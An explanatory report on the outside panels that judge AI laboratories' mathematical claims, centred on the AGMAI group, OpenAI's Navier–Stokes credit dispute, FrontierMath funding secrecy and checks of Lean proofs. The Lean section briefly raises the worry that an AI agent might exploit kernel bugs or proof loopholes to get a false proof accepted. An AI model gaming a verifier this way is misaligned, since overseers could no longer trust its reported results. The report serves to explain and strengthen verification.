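# Advisory boards that review AI laboratories' research claims: their design, their powers and their record

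## Why AI laboratories ask outsiders to judge their results

An advisory board is a standing group of outsiders that gives a company advice it is free to reject. In September 2026 nine academics, most of them mathematicians, formed one to advise AI companies on the proofs their models produce, after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, approached some of them. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, which is called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AI companies had consulted outside experts before, on ethics and safety as well as on science, but AGMAI is the clearest case of a panel that deals with scientific results from a model nobody outside the company can use. Such a panel may judge well and still change nothing, because the company controls its models, announcements and research plans.

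### Claims that nobody outside can repeat

A research claim is a laboratory's public statement that its model or staff have found, proved or measured something. Many recent claims in mathematics rest on internal models, which their developers use but have not released, so outsiders cannot repeat the results. OpenAI is not the only laboratory to make such claims. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that an unreleased research version of Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, improved on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis after a day and a half of computation.

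AI-written proofs are difficult to judge, even though a proof should be the easiest kind of claim to check because the whole argument is on the page. In Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns that automated techniques can produce plausible but wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones. Journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

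Formalization deals with part of the problem. It means writing a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. A human reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one mathematicians care about, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. The check also doesn't establish whether the idea is new, who had it first, or whether it matters.

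Secrecy about the model also prevents outsiders from running it again to see how often it fails, and from searching its training data for somebody else's unpublished draft. In August 2026, OpenAI put the computing cost of ten new results at about $2,000. Senén Barro Ameneiro, who directs a research centre on intelligent technologies in Santiago de Compostela, accepted the proofs but not the cost estimate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, he compared the company to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but leaves out the others he bought. He also knew of no published prompts. Laboratories can take a long time to publish their methods. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to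 rein in AI use* points out that the details did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

### Review, release advice and decision power

Outsiders can do three jobs for a laboratory, and people can easily assume that a panel does all three when it does only one. Review means judging whether a claim is correct, new, properly credited and important. Release advice means recommending when, where and in what form to make a result public. Decision power is the authority to delay, forbid or require an action, regardless of what the company's management prefers.

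Suppose an AI company's internal model produces a 90-page proof of an old conjecture about prime numbers, along with a Lean file that passes the computer check. The company sends both to a panel of number theorists. They first check the theorem stated in the Lean file and find that it matches the conjecture as specialists understand it. They then search the literature and find that the central trick, on page 40, comes from a 2019 doctoral thesis that the write-up does not cite. They conclude that the proof is correct and important, that most of it is new, and that the thesis's author deserves credit for the key step.

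The panel then advises the company on release. It recommends that the company write to the thesis author, spend two months on a readable version, and place the paper in a public repository before issuing any press release. The company may follow this advice, or it may post the proof on its own website the next morning because a rival is rumoured to be close.

The number theorists could hold the proof back for the two months only if they had decision power, under a contract that required the panel's consent for every announcement. A broader contract might also let them forbid the company to run its model on neighbouring conjectures that doctoral students are working on. Without such a contract, the management decides, however good the review was.

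Uptake is the share of a panel's recommendations that the company carries out. If the imaginary company writes to the author of the thesis and uses the repository but skips the two-month rewrite, uptake is two out of three. Influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the panel. If the company had already planned to write the letter and use the repository, the panel had no influence. Anyone can calculate uptake from published documents, but measuring influence requires knowing the company's earlier plans, which outsiders seldom see.

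### From the unit distance problem to Navier–Stokes

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Futurism quotes the company as saying this was the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field". OpenAI had arranged an informal outside review of this one result by giving several mathematicians early access, and it published their reactions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who later joined AGMAI, called the solution a milestone.

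The 11-page Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics was published on 2 June with the backing of more than 150 professors. It grew out of a meeting the previous autumn at Leiden University's Lorentz Center, where about 60 researchers and policymakers discussed what technology would do to mathematics. Some of them spent the following months arguing over the text. The declaration called on everyone in the field, including companies, to disclose the use of AI, credit the earlier work on which results build, and put papers through peer review. It also called for extra scrutiny of AI-written proofs, government regulation of the industry, and public funding so that universities could keep up with it. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden who helped draft the text, considered the call for commercial companies to follow its principles the crucial part.

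Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that the signatories also attributed companies' shortcomings to a strong commercial incentive to overstate what products can do. They complained that publicity followed "market timelines" rather than the slower pace of human review. Ulrike Tillmann, vice-president of the International Mathematical Union and another future member of AGMAI, wrote an endorsement, but none of this was binding on companies.

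In August, OpenAI published the ten results whose cost Barro questioned. An internal version of its model Astra produced them, in fields that included geometry, group theory and cryptography. OpenAI released the model's account of its reasoning with the paper and invited mathematicians to review the work. It expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on these disciplines, including the Leiden signatories, and agreed that attribution must honestly reflect how each result came about.

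A month later OpenAI announced a much larger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody had settled whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the velocity growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal system, that blow-up can occur, along with a write-up and a Lean formalization. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that run on the model and exchange messages, had reached the proof in about 88 hours, and formalizing it took another 17. At a news conference covered in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, company representatives said a similar effort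 would have cost a customer $15 million.

The Next Web noted that OpenAI first described the result on a press call, without publishing the proof. Once the Lean version was out, mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still made its assessment conditional on further scrutiny. The dispute that followed was over credit for the result.

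### The dispute over credit

Just before midnight on 7 September, New York time, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted his own results and a four-page statement about OpenAI's conduct. His co-author, Levent Alpöge, works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes the project as a private collaboration. The two had proved blow-up for three related systems of equations, each describing a fluid subject to a smooth outside force. The last system was the three-dimensional Euler equations, which are Navier–Stokes without friction. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, OpenAI reported blow-up for Euler with no outside force, which is a stronger result, and then for Navier–Stokes with an outside force, which the Clay Institute's rules permit.

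Buckmaster's account begins with about a year of work using AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, into which he and Alpöge put all their drafts. They had their main results on 15 August. The later dates come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. On 3 September, amid rumours that Anthropic had solved a major problem, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the work was private. On 6 September he spoke twice with that mathematician and with Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, and learned that the company had a proof for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. He wrote that almost nobody else was pursuing that route. He asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt and was told, after some delay, that it had done so after news of his work arrived. When he asked about his Codex sessions,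 OpenAI's staff told him that the model had not looked up user data, but they did not answer his question about training. By his account, OpenAI then offered him two options. He and Alpöge could publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published on Navier–Stokes, or he could write up the Navier–Stokes proof himself, with credit to OpenAI's model and without Alpöge as an author. He refused both. He says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. The Insider's *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»* stresses that Buckmaster does not accuse OpenAI of theft. He says he does not know whether the company used his data.

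OpenAI's account begins on 1 September, when its staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour and a jump in the internal model's performance prompted them to try the model on all the open Millennium problems. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company wrote that they realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Once the proof was complete and checked on 6 September, they contacted the pair, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too, to offer a concurrent release and recognise their priority. They offered to show the pair their prompts and, later, the proof. The company said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could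 not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It added that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler theorems are not the same. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, denied having asked for the removal of Alpöge's name. At a press briefing he said that the model had solved Euler by totally different means. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, but Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it.

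The two accounts agree on much. In both, OpenAI started after a rumour about the pair's work, and OpenAI itself does not rule out an indirect contribution from their data. The public has only the word of the people in the conversation about the authorship offer. A formal proof in Lean cannot settle the question of credit, because it certifies a theorem but does not record where the idea came from. The training records might settle more, but OpenAI holds them, so an outsider reviewing the question would need the company's cooperation.

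Another complaint holds even if OpenAI's version is entirely right, because it concerns a part of the story that nobody disputes. Mathematicians consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising early results and then rush to finish first. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone behaved this way, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until publication.

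### The medallists' statement and the launch of AGMAI

Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a protest. One of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted the full text on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argued that famous problems used to serve as landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. In their view, companies that treat open problems as a benchmark pursue solutions without the understanding that solutions used to indicate, and producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage that understanding. They also objected to hurried announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing relevant earlier work, which they said raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism.

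They asked companies, the mathematical community and society at large to address these issues urgently. Their request was far less specific than the Leiden signatories' earlier one. They set no deadline, named no standard for write-ups and did not ask for an advisory board.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Others disagreed, including Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, and that they already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. If an AI proof takes many mathematicians to interpret, he argued, so do some human proofs. Gowers also explained publicly why he had not signed.

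OpenAI meanwhile had a growing stock of unpublished proofs. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company's announcement of 21 September, reports that the internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The pace had surprised the company's mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to inform the field. Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to that statement. He expected AI laboratories to spin whatever the group said, but thought that refusing to join would have given OpenAI an easier publicity win by letting it portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites.

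Jerome Buzzi, in a comment under Hairer's post, wondered what use such advice could be, since the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards. OpenAI did employ mathematicians, but they had not prevented the September dispute. Hiring could not give the company standing among the people who had signed the protest. OpenAI also needed their work because, as the medallists had pointed out, ideas conceived by AI never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

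OpenAI originally proposed an external advisory board. The mathematicians it approached decided, with its agreement, to create an independent group instead and invite others to join. Its members are unpaid and, as the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) wrote at its launch, have no decision-making power at any AI company. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the large number of results it reported from its internal model.

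## Who appoints, pays and informs the panel

When a company sets up its own advisory board, it usually chooses the members, pays them, sets their questions and decides what they may see. Each of these powers can weaken the advice, even if every member is honest. AGMAI's founders denied OpenAI most of these powers by forming their own group. But OpenAI still holds the unpublished proofs and the records behind them, so it controls what the group can see.

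### How OpenAI's board became an independent group

In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), Melanie Matchett Wood, one of AGMAI's nine members, said the mathematicians had declined OpenAI's proposed board. She thought an independent group could serve the mathematical community much better. The members also did not want "any special relationship with OpenAI", because they wanted to be free to advise any company. The charter on AGMAI's website gives a gentler but compatible account, in which the mathematicians chose independence "in agreement with OpenAI".

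OpenAI had handled an earlier advisory group differently. The company itself announced the advisers to its nonprofit commission and named Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to governors of California, to convene them. A mathematics board set up the same way would have depended on the company for its membership and probably for its continued existence.

### Who picks and removes the members

A company that picks its advisers can get friendly but sincere advice by inviting respected people who already like the technology and passing over those who would ask about training data. The power to remove members does more harm, because a member who is thinking of criticising an announcement knows that the company may not invite them back. A company can also let a board shrink by not replacing members who leave.

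OpenAI does not control who belongs to AGMAI. Darth Sahara (2026), summarising the company's terms for the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*, reports that the group's membership can change without OpenAI's consent. The charter has no rules on how long members serve, how they choose a successor or when they may exclude someone. This is understandable in a group that formed within days of a public row, but it means the nine members answer only to each other, since mathematicians at large have no say over the membership either.

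The members are François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge, Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, and Wood of Harvard. None lists an AI company as an affiliation.

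The nine members do not all take the same view of the companies. Three of them, Gowers, Hairer and Witten, hold the Fields Medal, but only Hairer is among the 25 medallists listed as signatories of the September protest on Tao's blog. De Lellis, who is not a medallist, could not have been an initial signatory, though he and the others could add their names later. Gowers (2026) explained his position in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, four days before the group's launch. The inclusion of both Hairer and Gowers may suggest that members were not chosen to suit either the companies or the protesters.

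### Who pays, and what else the members might owe

Paid advisers have a reason to consider whether they will be hired again, which gives others a reason to discount their advice even when it is sound. AGMAI's members accept no payment for this work. According to Hairer, the Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical support, so far mainly help with IT, legal questions and communications.

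Working without pay restricts membership to people who can spare the time. A professor with a secure chair can give up several weeks to read AI-written proofs much more easily than a lecturer with five courses to teach or a postdoctoral researcher looking for the next job. The Institute pays the other expenses, and two of the nine members work there. The charter gives no figure for this support and does not state whether any donor funds it.

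An earlier dispute in mathematics shows why outsiders ask about such details. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had built the FrontierMath benchmark from new, unpublished problems so that no model could have been trained on them. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2% on it, and that OpenAI's o3 scored slightly above 25% in a demonstration in December 2024. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. An Epoch AI contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the funding.

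OpenAI's sponsorship also came with access to many of the problems and their solutions, according to the news report *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, and Epoch AI did not disclose this before the o3 announcement either. The contractor argued that contributors should have known their work might help to improve AI models before deciding whether to take part. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that some contributors were unhappy about OpenAI's privileged access.

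This arrangement did damage even without proof that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. A high score impresses people only if the company could not have prepared for the test, and readers had to trust OpenAI and its contractor on that point. The contributors had also lost the chance to refuse. Naming OpenAI as a sponsor in the acknowledgements would not have revealed that its money came with secrecy and access.

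Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University, argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that naming donors does not manage their influence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts set up by the United Nations, names its funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. It does not publish the amounts, the conditions, the split between money and help in kind, or its members' personal interests. The researchers stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture, and Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and a pooled fund so that no single government's money is tied to particular work.

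By their standard, AGMAI has done well on funding and less well on personal interests. Refusing money from the company removes the largest donor problem, which is better than disclosing it. But the charter's promise covers only payment "for this work". A mathematician could keep that promise and still consult for an AI company on something else, own its shares, use its unreleased models for free, or work in a department it sponsors. There is no sign that any of the nine has such ties, but the charter contains no declaration of interests that would let readers check.

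A letter from mathematicians in the Royal Society that same month followed a much stricter rule, which excluded signatories who had worked with the AI industry. Green (2026) presented it on Tao's blog in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, and Tao added that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry on various projects. The rule suits a protest letter, whose signatories mainly need to be free of suspected conflicts of interest. Members of an advisory panel also need to understand how the models work, and the same rule would exclude some of the people who understand them best.

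Declarations of interest would be easier for AGMAI to introduce. It has nine members, so a public register would fit on one page. Tucker and colleagues describe several models it could copy from scientific bodies: the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review them in confidence.

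### Who sets the agenda, and what the members see

Whoever writes a panel's question can rule out most of the possible answers. If a company asks its panel how to release a hundred proofs, the panel may never consider whether the company should have attempted problems that doctoral students were working on. OpenAI set AGMAI's first task in this way.

However, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that OpenAI lets the members offer unsolicited advice and comment publicly on the company's effect on mathematics, though it excluded advice on how quickly it should advance its internal mathematical research. AGMAI also put a feedback form on its website on launch day, and Wood said that mathematicians were already using it that day. Lack of time probably limits the members more than these rules do, because the nine of them are unpaid and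 have more than a hundred results to consider, which will leave little time for their own questions.

An agenda can also become lopsided without any company's influence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members, and that readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from considered judgement or from the panel's composition. A group of established professors could similarly spend more time on citation standards than on what a third-year doctoral student should do when a machine solves her thesis problem.

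The panel's access to information matters even more than its agenda. A company that controls access can show the panel twenty proofs and leave out the thousands of failed attempts, or send the files the evening before a press conference, too late for the panel to change much beyond the wording. OpenAI plans to consult AGMAI's members while it assesses the significance of new results and prepares them for publication, so the members should see results before the public does, but the charter doesn't specify how long before.

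The charter also does not give members a right to inspect prompts, failed runs or training data. Without these records, the group could not settle a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster. AGMAI carefully refers to results that OpenAI reports its internal model has produced, and does not vouch for where they came from.

The UN panel has struggled with the same dependence. The panel warned in its report that many safety assessments come from developers, yet, as Tucker and colleagues point out, it based its own claims about AI capabilities largely on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Ignoring company evidence would leave such panels little to discuss, and Tucker and colleagues ask them only to explain how they correct for its origin. AGMAI could do this by stating in each recommendation what OpenAI showed the members and what they asked for but did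 not get.

### Secrecy, publication and the company's reply

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because no company will show unpublished proofs to people who may post them online. Hairer writes that the members have signed nothing restricting what they say in public or whose advice they seek, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". He does not specify these requirements, but they presumably cover the unreleased proofs and perhaps technical details of the model.

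If OpenAI decides what counts as confidential, secrecy could extend beyond the mathematics to the company's relationship with the panel, as it did with FrontierMath, where contributors did not know who was paying. A member who resigned over a rejected recommendation might then be unable to explain why. A simple safeguard would be to limit confidentiality to the content of unreleased results and end it when the company publishes them.

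Even well-drafted secrecy rules put members in an awkward position with their colleagues. OpenAI reports solutions in most areas of mathematics, so some of the nine members will probably learn that a problem has been solved while people they know are still working on it. A member might see a proof of a conjecture that a colleague's student has spent two years on, and would then have to either keep quiet while the student continues or break a confidence to warn her. Members could also, without quite meaning to, steer their own research away from problems they know the AI has solved. The charter has no rule for such cases. Releasing results earlier would shorten the period of silence, but it would leave less time for the careful write-ups that mathematicians have been demanding.

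The rules on publication are much clearer. AGMAI promises to publish its recommendations to companies on its own website, and OpenAI accepts that the members may publish their conclusions without its involvement. If the company had controlled publication, it could have released only the favourable conclusions. Publishing the recommendations also lets outsiders see how many of them companies adopt.

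It is less clear what AGMAI will do when its members disagree. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel smoothed over its disputes, noting only that no member endorsed every point. AGMAI has people on both sides of the medallists' protest, and a recommendation all nine can accept may well be vague. Publishing minority opinions would help, but the charter neither promises them nor rules them out.

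OpenAI does not have to reply to the group's recommendations. The charter leaves each company responsible for its own decisions, and Hairer accepts that AI laboratories can ignore the group. According to Darth Sahara, OpenAI intends to take the recommendations into account, but this is a statement of goodwill and sets no deadline. If the group advised OpenAI to wait six weeks and the company published after two without replying, nobody outside could tell whether it disagreed, forgot, or had a reason it could not share. This would be the easiest gap in AGMAI's terms to close, because a duty to answer each recommendation in writing would leave every decision with OpenAI while making it harder for the company to quietly drop advice.

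### OpenAI's description and the group's own

News reports based on OpenAI's post described a rather different body from the one in the charter. *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, gives the company's wording on the group's role, and Rai gives the fullest list of its tasks.

| | OpenAI's account, as the press reported it | The members' account |
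|---|---|---|
| Origin | Rai writes that OpenAI formed the group | Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the mathematicians declined OpenAI's board and organised independently |
| Role | WAM quotes "a bridge to the mathematical community and broader public" | AGMAI offers "one possible channel of communication" |
| Whom it advises | OpenAI | Any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly |
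| Tasks | Reviewing results, assessing their significance, and advising on their release, on research standards and on the use of AI tools in research and learning | Advising companies on their dealings with mathematicians, including the responsible presentation and release of results |

The reporters seem to have been simplifying when they said OpenAI founded the group, since OpenAI wrote on its own page that it was "working with" an independent group. The difference over reviewing is more serious, because the charter does not commit the members to checking whether proofs are correct. Readers told that nine famous mathematicians will review OpenAI's results could easily conclude, once the results appear, that the nine have vouched for them.

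OpenAI's list also includes advice on how its own tools can support mathematical research and teaching, a subject the members did not mention when they described their purpose. They may be glad to give this advice, but it would help OpenAI's sales as well as mathematics, and the same nine people would also be judging how the company presents its results.

### Hairer's reasons for joining

Hairer published his reasons the day after the launch, in response to what he called a torrent of misinformation. In his view, AI companies had been putting important results on their own websites with dreadful scholarship and little effort at presentation. His first reason was that he did not see how mathematicians could keep complaining about this if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better, whether or not it asked in good faith. He also felt it would be hypocritical to demand urgent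 action, as the medallists' statement had done, and then back out of the first real chance of a conversation for fear of criticism.

He also argues on practical grounds against refusing on principle to talk to the laboratories. Mathematicians will settle many questions about credit, priority and understanding among themselves, he writes, but AI has already changed their research profoundly, and refusing to talk would mean ignoring that change.

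He concedes to the critics that the nine are not a representative sample of their profession, which has a wide range of strongly held opinions, that whatever they recommend will upset a sizeable part of it, and that they may do a terrible job. Most of his reasons would still hold if they did, because they explain why a critic should answer when a company asks, though they give no grounds for expecting the company to listen.

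In his comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi also suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn what the new tools can do. The profession can do this and advise OpenAI as well, and Hairer clearly expects it to do both. But the more time these nine people spend on OpenAI's release plans, the less they have for new rules for journals or doctoral training.

### Selection, representation and publicity

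Even people who admire every member could criticize how the group was selected. OpenAI approached some mathematicians, who then invited others, but neither the charter nor Hairer's post identifies the first mathematicians or explains what they looked for in the rest. OpenAI's first choices may have shaped the group through the people those mathematicians knew and trusted. The International Mathematical Union or the national societies could have nominated members instead. That would have given the group a better claim to speak for the field, but it would have taken longer, and OpenAI already had the results.

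All nine members hold posts in western Europe or the United States, at some of the best-known institutions in mathematics. Eminence helps a panel get a company's attention, and it makes sense for people who advise on presenting major results to have refereed some. But these members are poorly placed to judge how a surge in machine-made theorems affects mathematicians who lack tenure or work far from these centres. The feedback form partly makes up for this. AGMAI promises to keep responses private unless their senders agree to publication, which should encourage frank answers but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the recommendations reflect what mathematicians wrote. An anonymised summary would solve most of that problem.

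The remaining objection is that OpenAI gains from the group whatever the group advises. On the day of the launch, Reece (2026) wrote on his personal blog that OpenAI had probably realised it had rushed out the Navier–Stokes result, and that the announcement sounded like "a good reset". This is one reader's impression, but he formed it before AGMAI had recommended anything. Independence makes the problem worse, because a panel that OpenAI neither chose nor paid improves the company's reputation more than its own panel would have. The members cannot prevent this, but under the terms OpenAI announced, they can say publicly when the company has ignored them, without needing its permission.

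## Checking whether a result is correct, new and important

AGMAI's charter does not commit its nine members to checking proofs, but somebody has to check them before a company can responsibly announce them. For a machine-made proof, reviewers must check that the formal statement matches the problem in the literature, that the proof holds without added assumptions, that the write-up credits earlier ideas, and that the result matters. They also need to know how many problems the company tried. Software can now establish that a proof holds, even one far too long for anyone to read. Most of the other work still needs an expert in the right field.

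### Matching the formal statement to the problem

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean among mathematicians for years, explains the checks in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof, and his first check is to compare that statement with the problem in the textbook. His example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample.

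People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily. The comparison becomes hard when Mathlib, Lean users' shared library of definitions and theorems, lacks the concepts involved. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, requires more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the library correctly defines the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement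 is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the proof fail.

A Lean file can also prove something true but smaller than the paper's claim. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from its internal model in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, without restrictions, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, many readers will assume that Lean code guarantees the whole paper. A specialist can find this kind of gap by comparing the paper's statement of the result with the code's, without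 reading either proof, so it is one of the easiest checks a panel could make.

### Compiling the proof and ruling out shortcuts

When a computer compiles a Lean file, a small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, makes the final check on each step. This part of the review depends more on hardware than on mathematical judgement. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

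A Lean file can compile and still prove less than it appears to. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the usual loopholes. An author can assume what needed proving by declaring it as a new axiom, or leave the placeholder "sorry" in a lemma that everything else depends on. Some commands also hand part of the verification to the compiler, which increases the amount of code readers have to trust. All of these are easy to detect because a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, and Mathlib uses three standard ones. Another tool, Comparator, tests whether the theorem in the file exactly matches the one in a separate list of statements, in case an author has quietly redefined a term.

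The kernel could also contain a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean's developers reported such bugs twice in August 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. His remedy is to run the same proof through several kernels, because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in ordinary set theory. It therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one or the software that runs it has a bug.

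Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a kernel bug rather than write a difficult proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen no agent try this unless asked to. He developed con-leche, so he has followed the problem closely, but a successful exploit would be the hardest to notice. Size is a more immediate obstacle. The largest Lean project de Moura mentions exceeds 50 million lines, and he concedes that checking with external kernels cannot currently handle developments of that size.

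### Errors in the manuscripts without Lean code

More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts had no Lean code, and the company withdrew three of these within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one of the three and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

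Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives the company's version, in which an internal audit found them. It also cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification. A later report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts. If the company's version is right, OpenAI could have avoided the withdrawals by auditing the papers a day earlier.

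Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have spared the company the embarrassment and let readers begin with the papers most likely to be correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without Lean verification.

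### Crediting earlier ideas

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came with Lean proofs, but within days experts complained that two of the most exciting ones used recent work without proper citation. One of the two improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says the proof of this result depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own.

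The other complaint concerned soficity, a property that a group has if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's paper showed that at least one group lacks the property. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. When he and his colleagues read the proof as they would a human one, they found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019. OpenAI had said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least ten years.

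Miller called the omissions deliberate and said they pointed to research misconduct. The missing credit is a serious fault, but it does not show intent, because a model can reproduce an argument without a record of its source. Fournier-Facio's view seems fairer. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the soficity ideas in the paper, while its publicity staff wanted to sound as impressive as possible. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results, promised small updates to the paper and corrected the press release. A panel that reviewed only the paper would have missed the problem with the press release, so it should review the announcement as well.

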